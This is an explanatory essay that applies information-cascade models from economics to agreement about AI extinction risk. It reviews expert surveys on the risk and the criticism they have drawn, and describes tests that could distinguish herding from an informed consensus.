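# Herding among AI risk believers and dismissers: is either side's agreement an information cascade?

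## What is an information cascade?

Some people who work on artificial intelligence worry that systems more capable than people might pursue goals their makers never intended, or serve people who mean harm, and that humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of its future. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) publicized this worry in a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Believers are people who think advanced AI carries a substantial risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control. Dismissers think that risk is negligible or not worth researchers' attention. Neither term implies anything about the quality of a person's reasons. Many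 researchers belong to neither group, because they have never considered the question or have thought about it and remain unsure.

Critics accuse both AI risk believers and dismissers of copying others on their own side. Critics of the believers say that a few founding thinkers, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed the case for alarm and that most later believers took it on trust, so the agreement of thousands is little more evidence than the agreement of the first few. Some of this criticism comes from inside the field. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of AI safety work but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that depended on them. Likewise,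 a machine learning researcher who dismisses the risk may have read none of the arguments and may hold the view only because eminent colleagues do. Economists have a precise model of how sensible people can come to agree in this way, which makes the accusation easier to judge.

### The simple binary model

In an information cascade, people rationally set aside their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so later choices add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the idea and set out its simplest form. The version below follows a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

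The world is in one of two equally likely states, High or Low. People choose one after another, in an order everyone knows, whether to adopt or reject some course of action. Adopting is right if the state is High, rejecting is right if it is Low, and each person cares only about being right. Before choosing, each person receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. The signal matches the true state with probability p, which is between one half and one, and errors in different people's signals are independent. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals.

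Suppose p = 0.7 and Ann goes first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone can infer from her choice what she saw. If she adopts and Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If she adopts but his signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Carol now sees two adoptions. She knows that Ann had a favourable signal. Bob probably did too, although he may have had an unfavourable one and adopted on a coin toss. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, but Bob's choice still makes High more likely than not, so Carol adopts whatever her signal. The two adoptions raise the probability of High to about 75%, and an unfavourable signal of her own lowers it only to about 57%. Dan, who comes fourth, realises that Carol would have adopted in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position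 as Carol and also adopt whatever their signals.

If Bob had rejected, Carol would have inferred that the first two signals were opposite, and she would have been in the same position as Ann. A cascade begins as soon as adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse. After two people, there is no cascade only if Ann and Bob received opposite signals and Bob's coin went against Ann, which happens with probability p(1 − p), or 21%. In the other 79% of cases, a cascade has already begun. After ten people, only about one sequence in 2,500 has not produced a cascade.

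How often is the cascade right? Suppose that the state is High. Ann adopts with probability p. Given that, Bob adopts with probability p + (1 − p)/2, the second term being his coin. The product, p(p + 1)/2, comes to 59.5%, and it is the chance that a correct cascade starts with the first two people. The chance of a wrong one is 19.5%. Every undecided pair returns the process to its beginning, so the long-run chance of a correct cascade is 59.5 divided by 79, or in general

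p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which for p = 0.7 is about 75%. One person guessing alone would be right 70% of the time. A million people who watch one another therefore gain five percentage points over a hermit, and the evidence of nearly all of them goes to waste. If a hundred people laid their signals on the table and followed the majority, they would go wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

| Accuracy of one signal | Cascade running after two people | Cascade correct in the long run | Majority of three independent votes correct | Majority of 100 pooled signals correct |
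|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 75% | 56.6% | 57.5% | about 84% |
| 0.70 | 79% | 75.3% | 78.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 94.0% | 97.2% | over 99.99% |

If a torn person flips a coin, as Bob does, three people voting in separate rooms do better than a cascade of any length. The figures change a little under a different rule. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) describes a classroom version in which students draw balls from an urn and guess its main colour, and a torn student goes with her own draw. With p = 0.7, a cascade has then started after two people only 58% of the time, and it is eventually right about 84% of the time, which is better than with the coin but still far below what pooling everyone's draws would achieve.

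The waste can be much greater in a particular case. Banerjee (1992) reached the same idea independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and gives an example in which a hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially gives A a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels hers, so he follows the slight initial preference for A. The third learns nothing from his choice and goes to A too. All hundred end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had gone by his own signal, the third would have chosen B and so would everybody after. Copying was the second diner's best choice for himself, but it kept the ninety-eight people after him from learning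 his signal.

### Opinion leaders, small news and coarse choices

In the basic model, everyone's evidence is equally good. Suppose instead that Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. If Bob's signal contradicts Ann's choice, he now copies her because her signal is slightly more reliable, whereas in the basic model he would be torn. The cascade therefore starts with the second person instead of the third or later. An advantage of one percentage point has made Ann an opinion leader, someone whose view others weigh more heavily than their own evidence. The whole population is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone's signals were equally good. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove that everyone from the third person on would be better off if Ann were slightly worse informed than the rest, because Bob would then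 use his own signal and the others could learn from him.

The model gives reason to expect leaders to speak early, because the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. Some institutions have reversed this order. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority. Science has no such rule. The 1992 paper argues that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's adoption is likely to depend on the reputation of its early exponents. It also concedes that a wholly decisive first person is often unrealistic, and that a disproportionately influential one is more plausible.

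Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a thousand people have adopted because of Ann's and Bob's first two choices, and somebody then publishes one piece of unfavourable evidence as strong as a single private signal. The probability of High falls from 75% to 57%. If the next person's own signal is also unfavourable, her probability falls to about 36% and she rejects. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the cascade is over, however many people had joined it. This happens because everyone in the model understands that the thousand adoptions rest on only the first two choices. Conformity enforced by punishment, by contrast, hardens as numbers grow.

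Because cascades are fragile, a population has some chance to correct a wrong one. In the 1992 paper's example, with p = 0.75 and a thousand people, the last person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if there is no public news. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. A few people who ignore everyone else and announce their own signal can also correct wrong cascades. Peres and colleagues call these people "revealers" and prove that adding them makes wrong cascades die out, even though nobody can tell who they are. Under the best policy, the expected number of revealers grows only with the logarithm of the population.

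Cascades also require coarse choices. If people can only adopt or reject, someone who is 57% confident and someone who is 99% confident look the same to observers. If each person announces a probability instead, no evidence is lost. When Ann says 70%, Bob says 84% if his signal agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't, so Carol can infer his signal from his number, and Dan can infer Carol's from hers. Results vary when the number of options is between these extremes. The 2021 review covers menus of evenly spaced answers between 0 and 1, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. When p = 0.7 and the options are 0, ½ and 1, everyone chooses ½ from the start and nobody ever learns anything. Five options cut the typical error from 0.5 to under 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

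A signature on an open statement is a coarse signal of a person's private evidence. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both have signed the 2023 statement, and the published list shows neither their estimates nor the names of people who declined. A stated probability reveals more, but only if the person arrived at it with some care. Someone who says 10% because other people say 10% reveals little more than a signature would.

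### What a cascade is not

Herding is convergence on the same view or action, whatever the cause, and a cascade is one possible cause. People in the model would also herd without a cascade if they could all see each other's signals, and they would converge on the right choice. The 1992 paper lists other causes of uniformity: sanctions on people who deviate, advantages in doing what others do, and a preference for conformity. Agreement can also come from selection, when people who already hold a view join the group or stay in it. One of Banerjee's examples of doing what others do is academics working on a topic because it is "hot", and several of these causes probably act together in that case.

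Sanctions can make people hide what they think. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the 2023 statement, according to which it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI. Where that is so, members of a group may misjudge what most of the others privately think, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Carol, by contrast, fears no one and sincerely thinks that adopting is the better bet.

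A cascade also differs from deference, which is adopting a view because someone else holds it, without having assessed the reasons. Carol has assessed her evidence and overruled it. In these debates, the view she would hold if she gave no weight to the fact that others hold theirs is called her independent impression. Hers is that High has a 30% chance, while her considered view, after looking at Ann and Bob, is 57%. If she reported both figures, her copying would not deprive Dan of any information. Deference by someone with no evidence to report hides nothing either. In a later essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel calls it reasonable to defer to people one respects on AI risk, especially for those who know little about AI or have spent little time on the arguments. Deference does harm when an onlooker mistakes a deferrer's agreement for a second assessment.

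That mistake is double counting, which the 2021 review discusses under the names "persuasion bias" and "correlation neglect". In a true cascade, nobody makes it. Dan knows that Carol's choice carries no new information, so the shared estimate stays at 75% however long the queue grows. If he instead treated each adoption as an independent signal, three adoptions would put him at 93%, and ten at more than 99.9%. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in models where people make this mistake, a population can become certain of a falsehood, and herds become harder to dislodge as they grow, whereas rational cascades remain fragile. Outsiders can make the same mistake when they count how many people agree, and much of the herding charge against either side is an objection to that way of counting.

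A cascade can be right. With p = 0.7 it is right about 75% of the time, and with p = 0.9 close to 95%. To take an example from the 1992 paper, very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and the rest accept it because others do. If a group's agreement is a cascade, its size adds almost nothing to the evidence of its first few members. Whether those members were right depends on how good their evidence was.

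### Beliefs that people argue about

The model assumes that people choose once, in a fixed order, never revise, and see each other's choices without discussing them. One of the 1992 paper's criteria for choosing real examples is that people act on what others do, not on what others tell them. A dispute conducted over many years in essays, lectures and replies meets that criterion poorly. People who hear each other's reasons can check them, and a view that has survived checking by many competent critics is supported by more than the choices of its first two adherents.

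Cascades can form even when people talk to each other, though. In one extension that the 2021 review describes, everyone sees the private signal of the person immediately before them. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because the accumulated choices eventually outweigh two signals just as they outweighed one. In real conversation, people tend to pass on one or two reasons, seldom all the reasons they have collected from others. If asking takes a little effort, people eventually stop asking.

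Cost matters even more when people must pay for the evidence itself. Suppose Ann has paid a small fee for her signal and adopted, and Bob can buy a signal of the same quality. An unfavourable signal would only bring him to even odds, where copying Ann is as good as anything else, so the signal is worth nothing to him and he doesn't buy it. Nor does anyone after him, and the whole population relies on one person's evidence. This stretches the definition slightly, since Bob has declined to get a signal rather than ignored one. It is perhaps the most realistic variant for a busy researcher, who would need several weeks of reading outside her own subject to get a signal, and it applies equally to someone who accepts the risk without reading and someone who rejects it.

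The model fits AI risk poorly in two further ways. First, its signals are independent, whereas much of the evidence about extinction consists of arguments that everyone reads in the same few places. If an argument has a subtle flaw, readers who miss it will tend to miss it together, so even a hundred honest assessments, openly shared, are less informative than the hundred pooled signals in the table above. Second, there is no feedback about extinction. The 1992 paper describes a New Mexico village where growers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60% were planting it, but two years later 3% were, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They could judge the corn by eating it, but nobody can report back from extinction. Evidence about it has to come from arguments and from the behaviour of existing systems, and people can disagree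 about what that behaviour implies for the future.

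## Is there a consensus about AI risk on either side?

A cascade explains why people agree, so it makes sense to accuse a group of herding only if its members do agree. Researchers have polled AI experts about AI risk for more than a decade, and the answers poorly fit the usual picture of the dispute, in which a minority of believers share one alarming view and mainstream machine learning researchers dismiss it as fantasy.

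### The polls of 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed several groups of AI experts to find out how opinion divided between people who worried about superintelligent machines and people who ignored them or called them science fiction. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, was a leading voice among the worried. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

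Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, distrusted that sample and polled a more eminent one, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. Etzioni asked them when they thought superintelligence would arrive, using Bostrom's definition, roughly an intellect far better than the best human brains in almost every field. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. He published the result in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He justified the headline on the grounds that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

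The headline was about danger, but he had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, made this objection in the same magazine that November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can still think it dangerous. The answer options were also coarse in a way that matters for cascades, because "more than 25 years" covers both a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2045 and one who expects it in the year 3000.

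Another poll from the same year supports Dafoe and Russell. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors at two leading machine learning conferences in 2016. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to the group's *FAQ* on its survey methods. The same respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey series. Someone who held both median views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and counted towards his 92.5%. AAAI fellows may well have been more sceptical than conference authors. But only the quarter of fellows who answered "never" ruled out superintelligence, and Etzioni did not ask the others how dangerous they thought it would be.

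### What published researchers answered in the latest round

Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the newest round, conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

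The main extinction question has three versions, and each respondent sees one at random. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A narrower version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third adds the time limit "within the next 100 years".

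In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general version of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10%, 26% gave at least 25%, and about a quarter gave 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

The 2023 round had a larger sample and slightly lower answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Researchers are often both optimistic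 about AI and concerned about extinction, so a survey that finds them hopeful does not show that they dismiss the risk. Portfolio cites one such survey, by the Pew Research Center in 2025, in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years.

Researchers' probabilities are rough. In 2023 the median probability of extinction was 5% when the question asked about AI in general and 10% when it asked about losing control of AI, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Researchers' dates are no more consistent. In the 2024 round they gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. The median for the first date had already fallen from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts concedes that experts'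 predictions change with the wording of the question, and that predictions this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average.

This roughness makes the rise since 2023, when the median for the general version was 5%, harder to interpret. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents say 10% or more. A modest change of opinion can therefore double it. The survey supports saying that about half of the researchers who replied think the chance is at least one in ten, but it gives much weaker support to any claim that their concern doubled in a year.

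### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. For those questions, he said, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number.

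The assumption that troubled Dietterich is in a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be, which gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The three versions of the main extinction question do not make that assumption, so a researcher who thinks superhuman AI is impossible can answer 0% to any of them. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 5%, 5% and 10% for the three versions, so the assumption does not seem to explain the figures.

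Someone asked for the probability of extinction may still give a number for an event they would never have raised themselves. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and that she knows of no replication. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Her reply rules out rounding as the explanation, but a researcher who has hardly considered extinction may have no stable probability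 for a survey to measure.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and told Scientific American that its questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, and AI Impacts accepts that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Headlines about the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore overstate what the respondents said. The question does match the definition of a believer, which includes permanent loss of human control.

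Other critics doubt that the researchers who replied resemble those who didn't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), her online summary of the 2023 round, argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who send her extra work. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply and pointed out that the list of venues leaves out the main AI ethics conferences.

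AI Impacts tried to limit this bias in 2023 and to measure what was left of it:

- The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Nobody saw a mention of extinction before the third page.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if those who dropped out or skipped a question had been exactly the least worried, the median would still be 5%.
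- Only about 10% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough ceiling on the share who work on AI safety.
- Respondents who had thought about that subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.
- People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risks, so their absence pulls the overall figure down.

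The answers from people who had thought little about the subject are the best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5%. They are weaker evidence about the majority who did not respond, because an uninterested researcher who fills in the survey may differ from one who ignores it. Some people, including Dietterich, did not respond because of their views. A very small informal poll suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might have had the same reason, though Grace thinks this unlikely.

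With a response rate of 10%, even moderate differences between respondents and non-respondents would matter. About 760 people in the 2024 round gave a probability of 10% or more, which is less than 4% of the addresses invited. If the researchers who did not reply were half as likely to give such an answer, the share for the whole population would be about 28% instead of 51%. Respondents therefore need to be fairly typical for it to be true that about half of the field sees at least a one-in-ten chance, but a large minority could still hold that view even if the sample were considerably biased.

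### Why other polls find more concern, or less

The lowest recent figure comes from a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Judging by its size, this appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which AI Impacts criticises for a 4% response rate, an opaque choice of whom to invite, and the apparent exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts, Grace's group, runs a rival survey whose own response rate has fallen to 10%, so its criticism should be discounted somewhat.

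The two results are compatible in any case, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey ranked their worries in much the same way. Portfolio reports that 83% of them saw the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

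The highest figure comes from a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the poll used nearly the same question as AI Impacts had used in 2023. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The paper attributes the gap to several causes, including small changes of wording, answers in bands, two years of AI progress between the polls, and self-selection, since people who come to a public event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. Self-selection can produce strong agreement even when nobody has copied anyone else.

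Definitions account for other differences. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if no further safeguards appear. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can pass the financial threshold. Their estimate is therefore not directly comparable to the AI Impacts median, though it looks like the same figure with a much shorter deadline.

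Wording matters as much in a small poll of 103 people who had written AI papers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same poll but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that work. A "major risk" could be much less than extinction, and 103 people are too few to represent the field. Still, the 8% who dismissed the risk are a small share for what is supposed to be the mainstream view.

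### What believers agree on

The 2023 extinction statement is the closest thing believers have to a common text, but it gives no probability, date or policy. Prominent believers disagree on all three.

Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Yudkowsky rejects such percentages and holds that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists other estimates in a note. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no date.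 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do.

They also disagree about remedies. Yudkowsky has called for air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving thinks this is too little, since the companies could stop on their own. Neel Nanda, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work reduces that risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks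 AI development needs real government oversight.

Several of these remarks come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. They illustrate the range of opinion but can't show how common each view is. The 2024 AI Impacts survey of published researchers found a nearly even three-way split on pace: 34% were most optimistic about a future with faster AI progress over the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. They agreed more on safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

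### How much agreement is left to explain

Believers and dismissers are defined by whether they think AI risk is substantial, so agreement on that point within either group is not a sign of herding. A claim of herding has to be about how individual members came to their view, or why so many people hold it.

The size of each group depends on the cutoffs. If an answer of 1% or less counts as dismissal, about a quarter of the respondents to the 2024 survey were dismissers. The true share could be lower, because some of them may have thought a 1% chance of extinction well worth researchers' attention. If 10% counts as a substantial risk, 51% were believers and a little under a quarter fell in between. If the cutoff is 25%, only 26% were believers and about half fell in between. Non-response could also change these figures substantially. If the researchers who did not reply were twice as likely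 as respondents to answer 1% or less, dismissers would make up nearly half the field.

None of these counts shows a consensus among machine learning researchers that the risk is negligible. Anyone who accuses dismissers of herding is therefore accusing a minority, or at most about half the field, and dismissers can't claim to speak for the profession. Believers can't treat the survey as an endorsement either, because a researcher who answers 10% may disagree with them about everything else. The mainstream comes closest to a shared view on priorities, since most researchers seem to treat misinformation and other present harms as more pressing than extinction. A cascade could produce that ranking as easily as it could produce a belief.

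Many respondents had thought only "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, yet their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Their estimates can't have come from long study of the arguments. They may have come from general knowledge of how AI systems behave, or from repeating a figure heard from others, and we can't tell which from a survey that records only the number. If repetition is common, herding may be as much a problem among researchers in the middle as in either camp.

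## What evidence would tell a cascade from an informed consensus?

If a hundred researchers give the same answer to a survey question, each may have studied the matter, or ninety-eight may have copied the first two. The survey answers are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other information, such as what the researchers would have answered if they had never heard each other's views.

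### Five reasons why people agree

Many people in a cascade would be less confident if they set aside what others think, and some would change sides. Their agreement should also break easily.

An informed consensus comes from shared evidence. Each member would hold the view even if nobody else did, and a second group with the same evidence would probably reach the same view.

Selection can produce agreement even if members don't influence each other. Someone who thinks AI risk is silly is unlikely to apply for a job reducing it, and someone who thinks the risk is overwhelming may avoid a laboratory that builds the most powerful systems. If selection explains a group's agreement, most members leaned towards the view before they joined, and people who left or turned down an invitation think differently. A survey of current members would miss the people who left or declined, whose answers matter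 most here.

Agreement can also come from fear, since people who might lose a job, a grant or their colleagues' respect may say what those around them expect. If so, their private answers should differ from their public ones, and people with less to lose, such as retired or tenured researchers, should dissent more often. The agreement should weaken when the threat goes away, even without new evidence.

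Finally, some people have never considered the question and give whatever answer seems normal in their field. They would probably struggle to say when they formed their view and change their answers with the wording of the question, as estimates did in the experiment by Karger and colleagues.

These causes can reinforce each other. Suppose a few senior people make dissent risky and the doubters keep quiet. A newcomer sees only agreement and sensibly counts it as evidence. She has joined a cascade that fear started, but testing her for fear would reveal none because she sincerely believes what she says.

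### Knowledge as the best explanation

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge if knowledge explains it better than the alternatives, such as a shared bias. He gives three conditions under which it does. The people who agree must use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim (social calibration). Their view must appear to rest on several different lines of evidence that point the same way (apparent consilience). They must also be socially diverse, so that no one background or interest could easily account for their agreement.

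All three conditions are hard to apply to a dispute about extinction. Two people who answer 10% to the AI Impacts question may agree less than their answers suggest, because one may mean extinction and the other permanent disempowerment. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to check the theoretical arguments against, though experiments on existing systems could provide separate evidence. Diversity helps only if people's differences would lead them to make different mistakes, and people from ten countries who all learned the subject from the same three books may still make the same ones.

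Miller's conditions are a good description of what to hope for, but they don't measure how much of a group's agreement comes from copying. Economists have measured this in the laboratory, where they can see everyone's private evidence.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the binary model with paid participants. Each saw a ball in private and guessed in turn which of two urns it came from. Cascades usually formed when the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that a rational player would ignore her own ball. Because the experimenters knew every draw, they could identify the people who had guessed against their own evidence. Peres and colleagues note that many participants departed from the rational strategy, often by relying mainly or entirely on their own draw.

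If a participant's own ball agrees with the crowd, however, her guess between two urns doesn't show whether the ball influenced her. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) uses a game that removes this ambiguity. Each player receives a private number between −10 and 10, and the group has to predict whether all the numbers add up to more or less than zero. Before seeing her number, a player states a cutoff, the lowest number at which she would predict a positive total.

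Suppose everyone before a player has predicted a positive total. If she sets her cutoff at −10, she will predict a positive total whatever her number is, so she is in a cascade and the next player learns nothing from her prediction. If she sets it at −6, she will probably still agree with the others, because four-fifths of the possible numbers lie above −6. But she would dissent if her number were very low, so the next player learns a little from her agreement and would learn a lot from her dissent. A row of such players who all agree is a herd but not a cascade. An observer who saw only their predictions could not tell it from a cascade.

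In a survey, the equivalent of stating a cutoff is saying what would change your mind. But outside the laboratory, nobody can give researchers a private number, and people describe their own evidence imperfectly, so we have to rely on indirect tests. Six are worth using, though all of them can mislead.

### Can members explain the view and the best objections to it?

Members of an informed group should be able to give the main argument, state the strongest objection and explain why it doesn't persuade them. They should also differ somewhat in emphasis, because people who examine a question separately rarely weigh everything the same way. In a cascade, more people will be able to say only that knowledgeable people hold the view, and some will admit that their own evidence points weakly the other way. A stricter test, sometimes called an ideological Turing test, has each side write the other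 side's case, and judges from that other side try to tell the imitations from cases written by their own members.

People often learn a group's arguments after they join it, so their ability to explain those arguments well may be a result of agreeing. Asking when they first heard an argument and what they thought before helps a little, but people tend to remember changing their minds for better reasons than they actually had.

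A poor answer can mislead too. A physicist may reject a perpetual motion machine without knowing how it is supposed to work or how its inventor would defend it, because she is relying on the conservation of energy, which is excellent evidence. Such general knowledge should count as a reason if the person can state it and explain why it applies to the case.

### Whom do they defer to, and where do the chains end?

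Researchers can ask people to name those whose judgement most influenced them, put the same question to the people named, and continue until the chain stops. If the agreement is a cascade or simple deference, most chains will end with the same few people. If it is an informed consensus, the chains will be short, end with many different people, or lead to experiments and arguments that the respondents can describe.

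Tracing how an opinion passed from person to person is important because individuals can't see the whole chain. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people in real social networks often don't know whom their own informants listen to. Three friends who each tell you that a claim is true may all have heard it from one person, and they would sound the same to you if each had judged it separately.

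In this test, intellectual debt looks much like deference. Almost everyone who understands relativity could trace it to Einstein, but few of them believe it on his word. To separate the two, an interviewer can ask how much someone's own view would change if the person they named reversed position without giving a reason. The test can also miss a real cascade, because Dan, the fourth person in the binary model, copies the people ahead of him and has no particular leader to name. Someone in his position might answer "everyone in the field thinks so," which is a possible sign of a cascade.

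### Do groups that are out of contact reach the same view?

We can't usually check whether an opinion would have caught on if different people had spoken first, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories side by side. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world began at zero.

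In both runs of the experiment, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between groups of independent listeners. The website arranged the songs randomly in the first run and by popularity in the second, which made success more unequal and harder to predict. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Somebody who saw only one world might have assumed that its hit was simply the best song.

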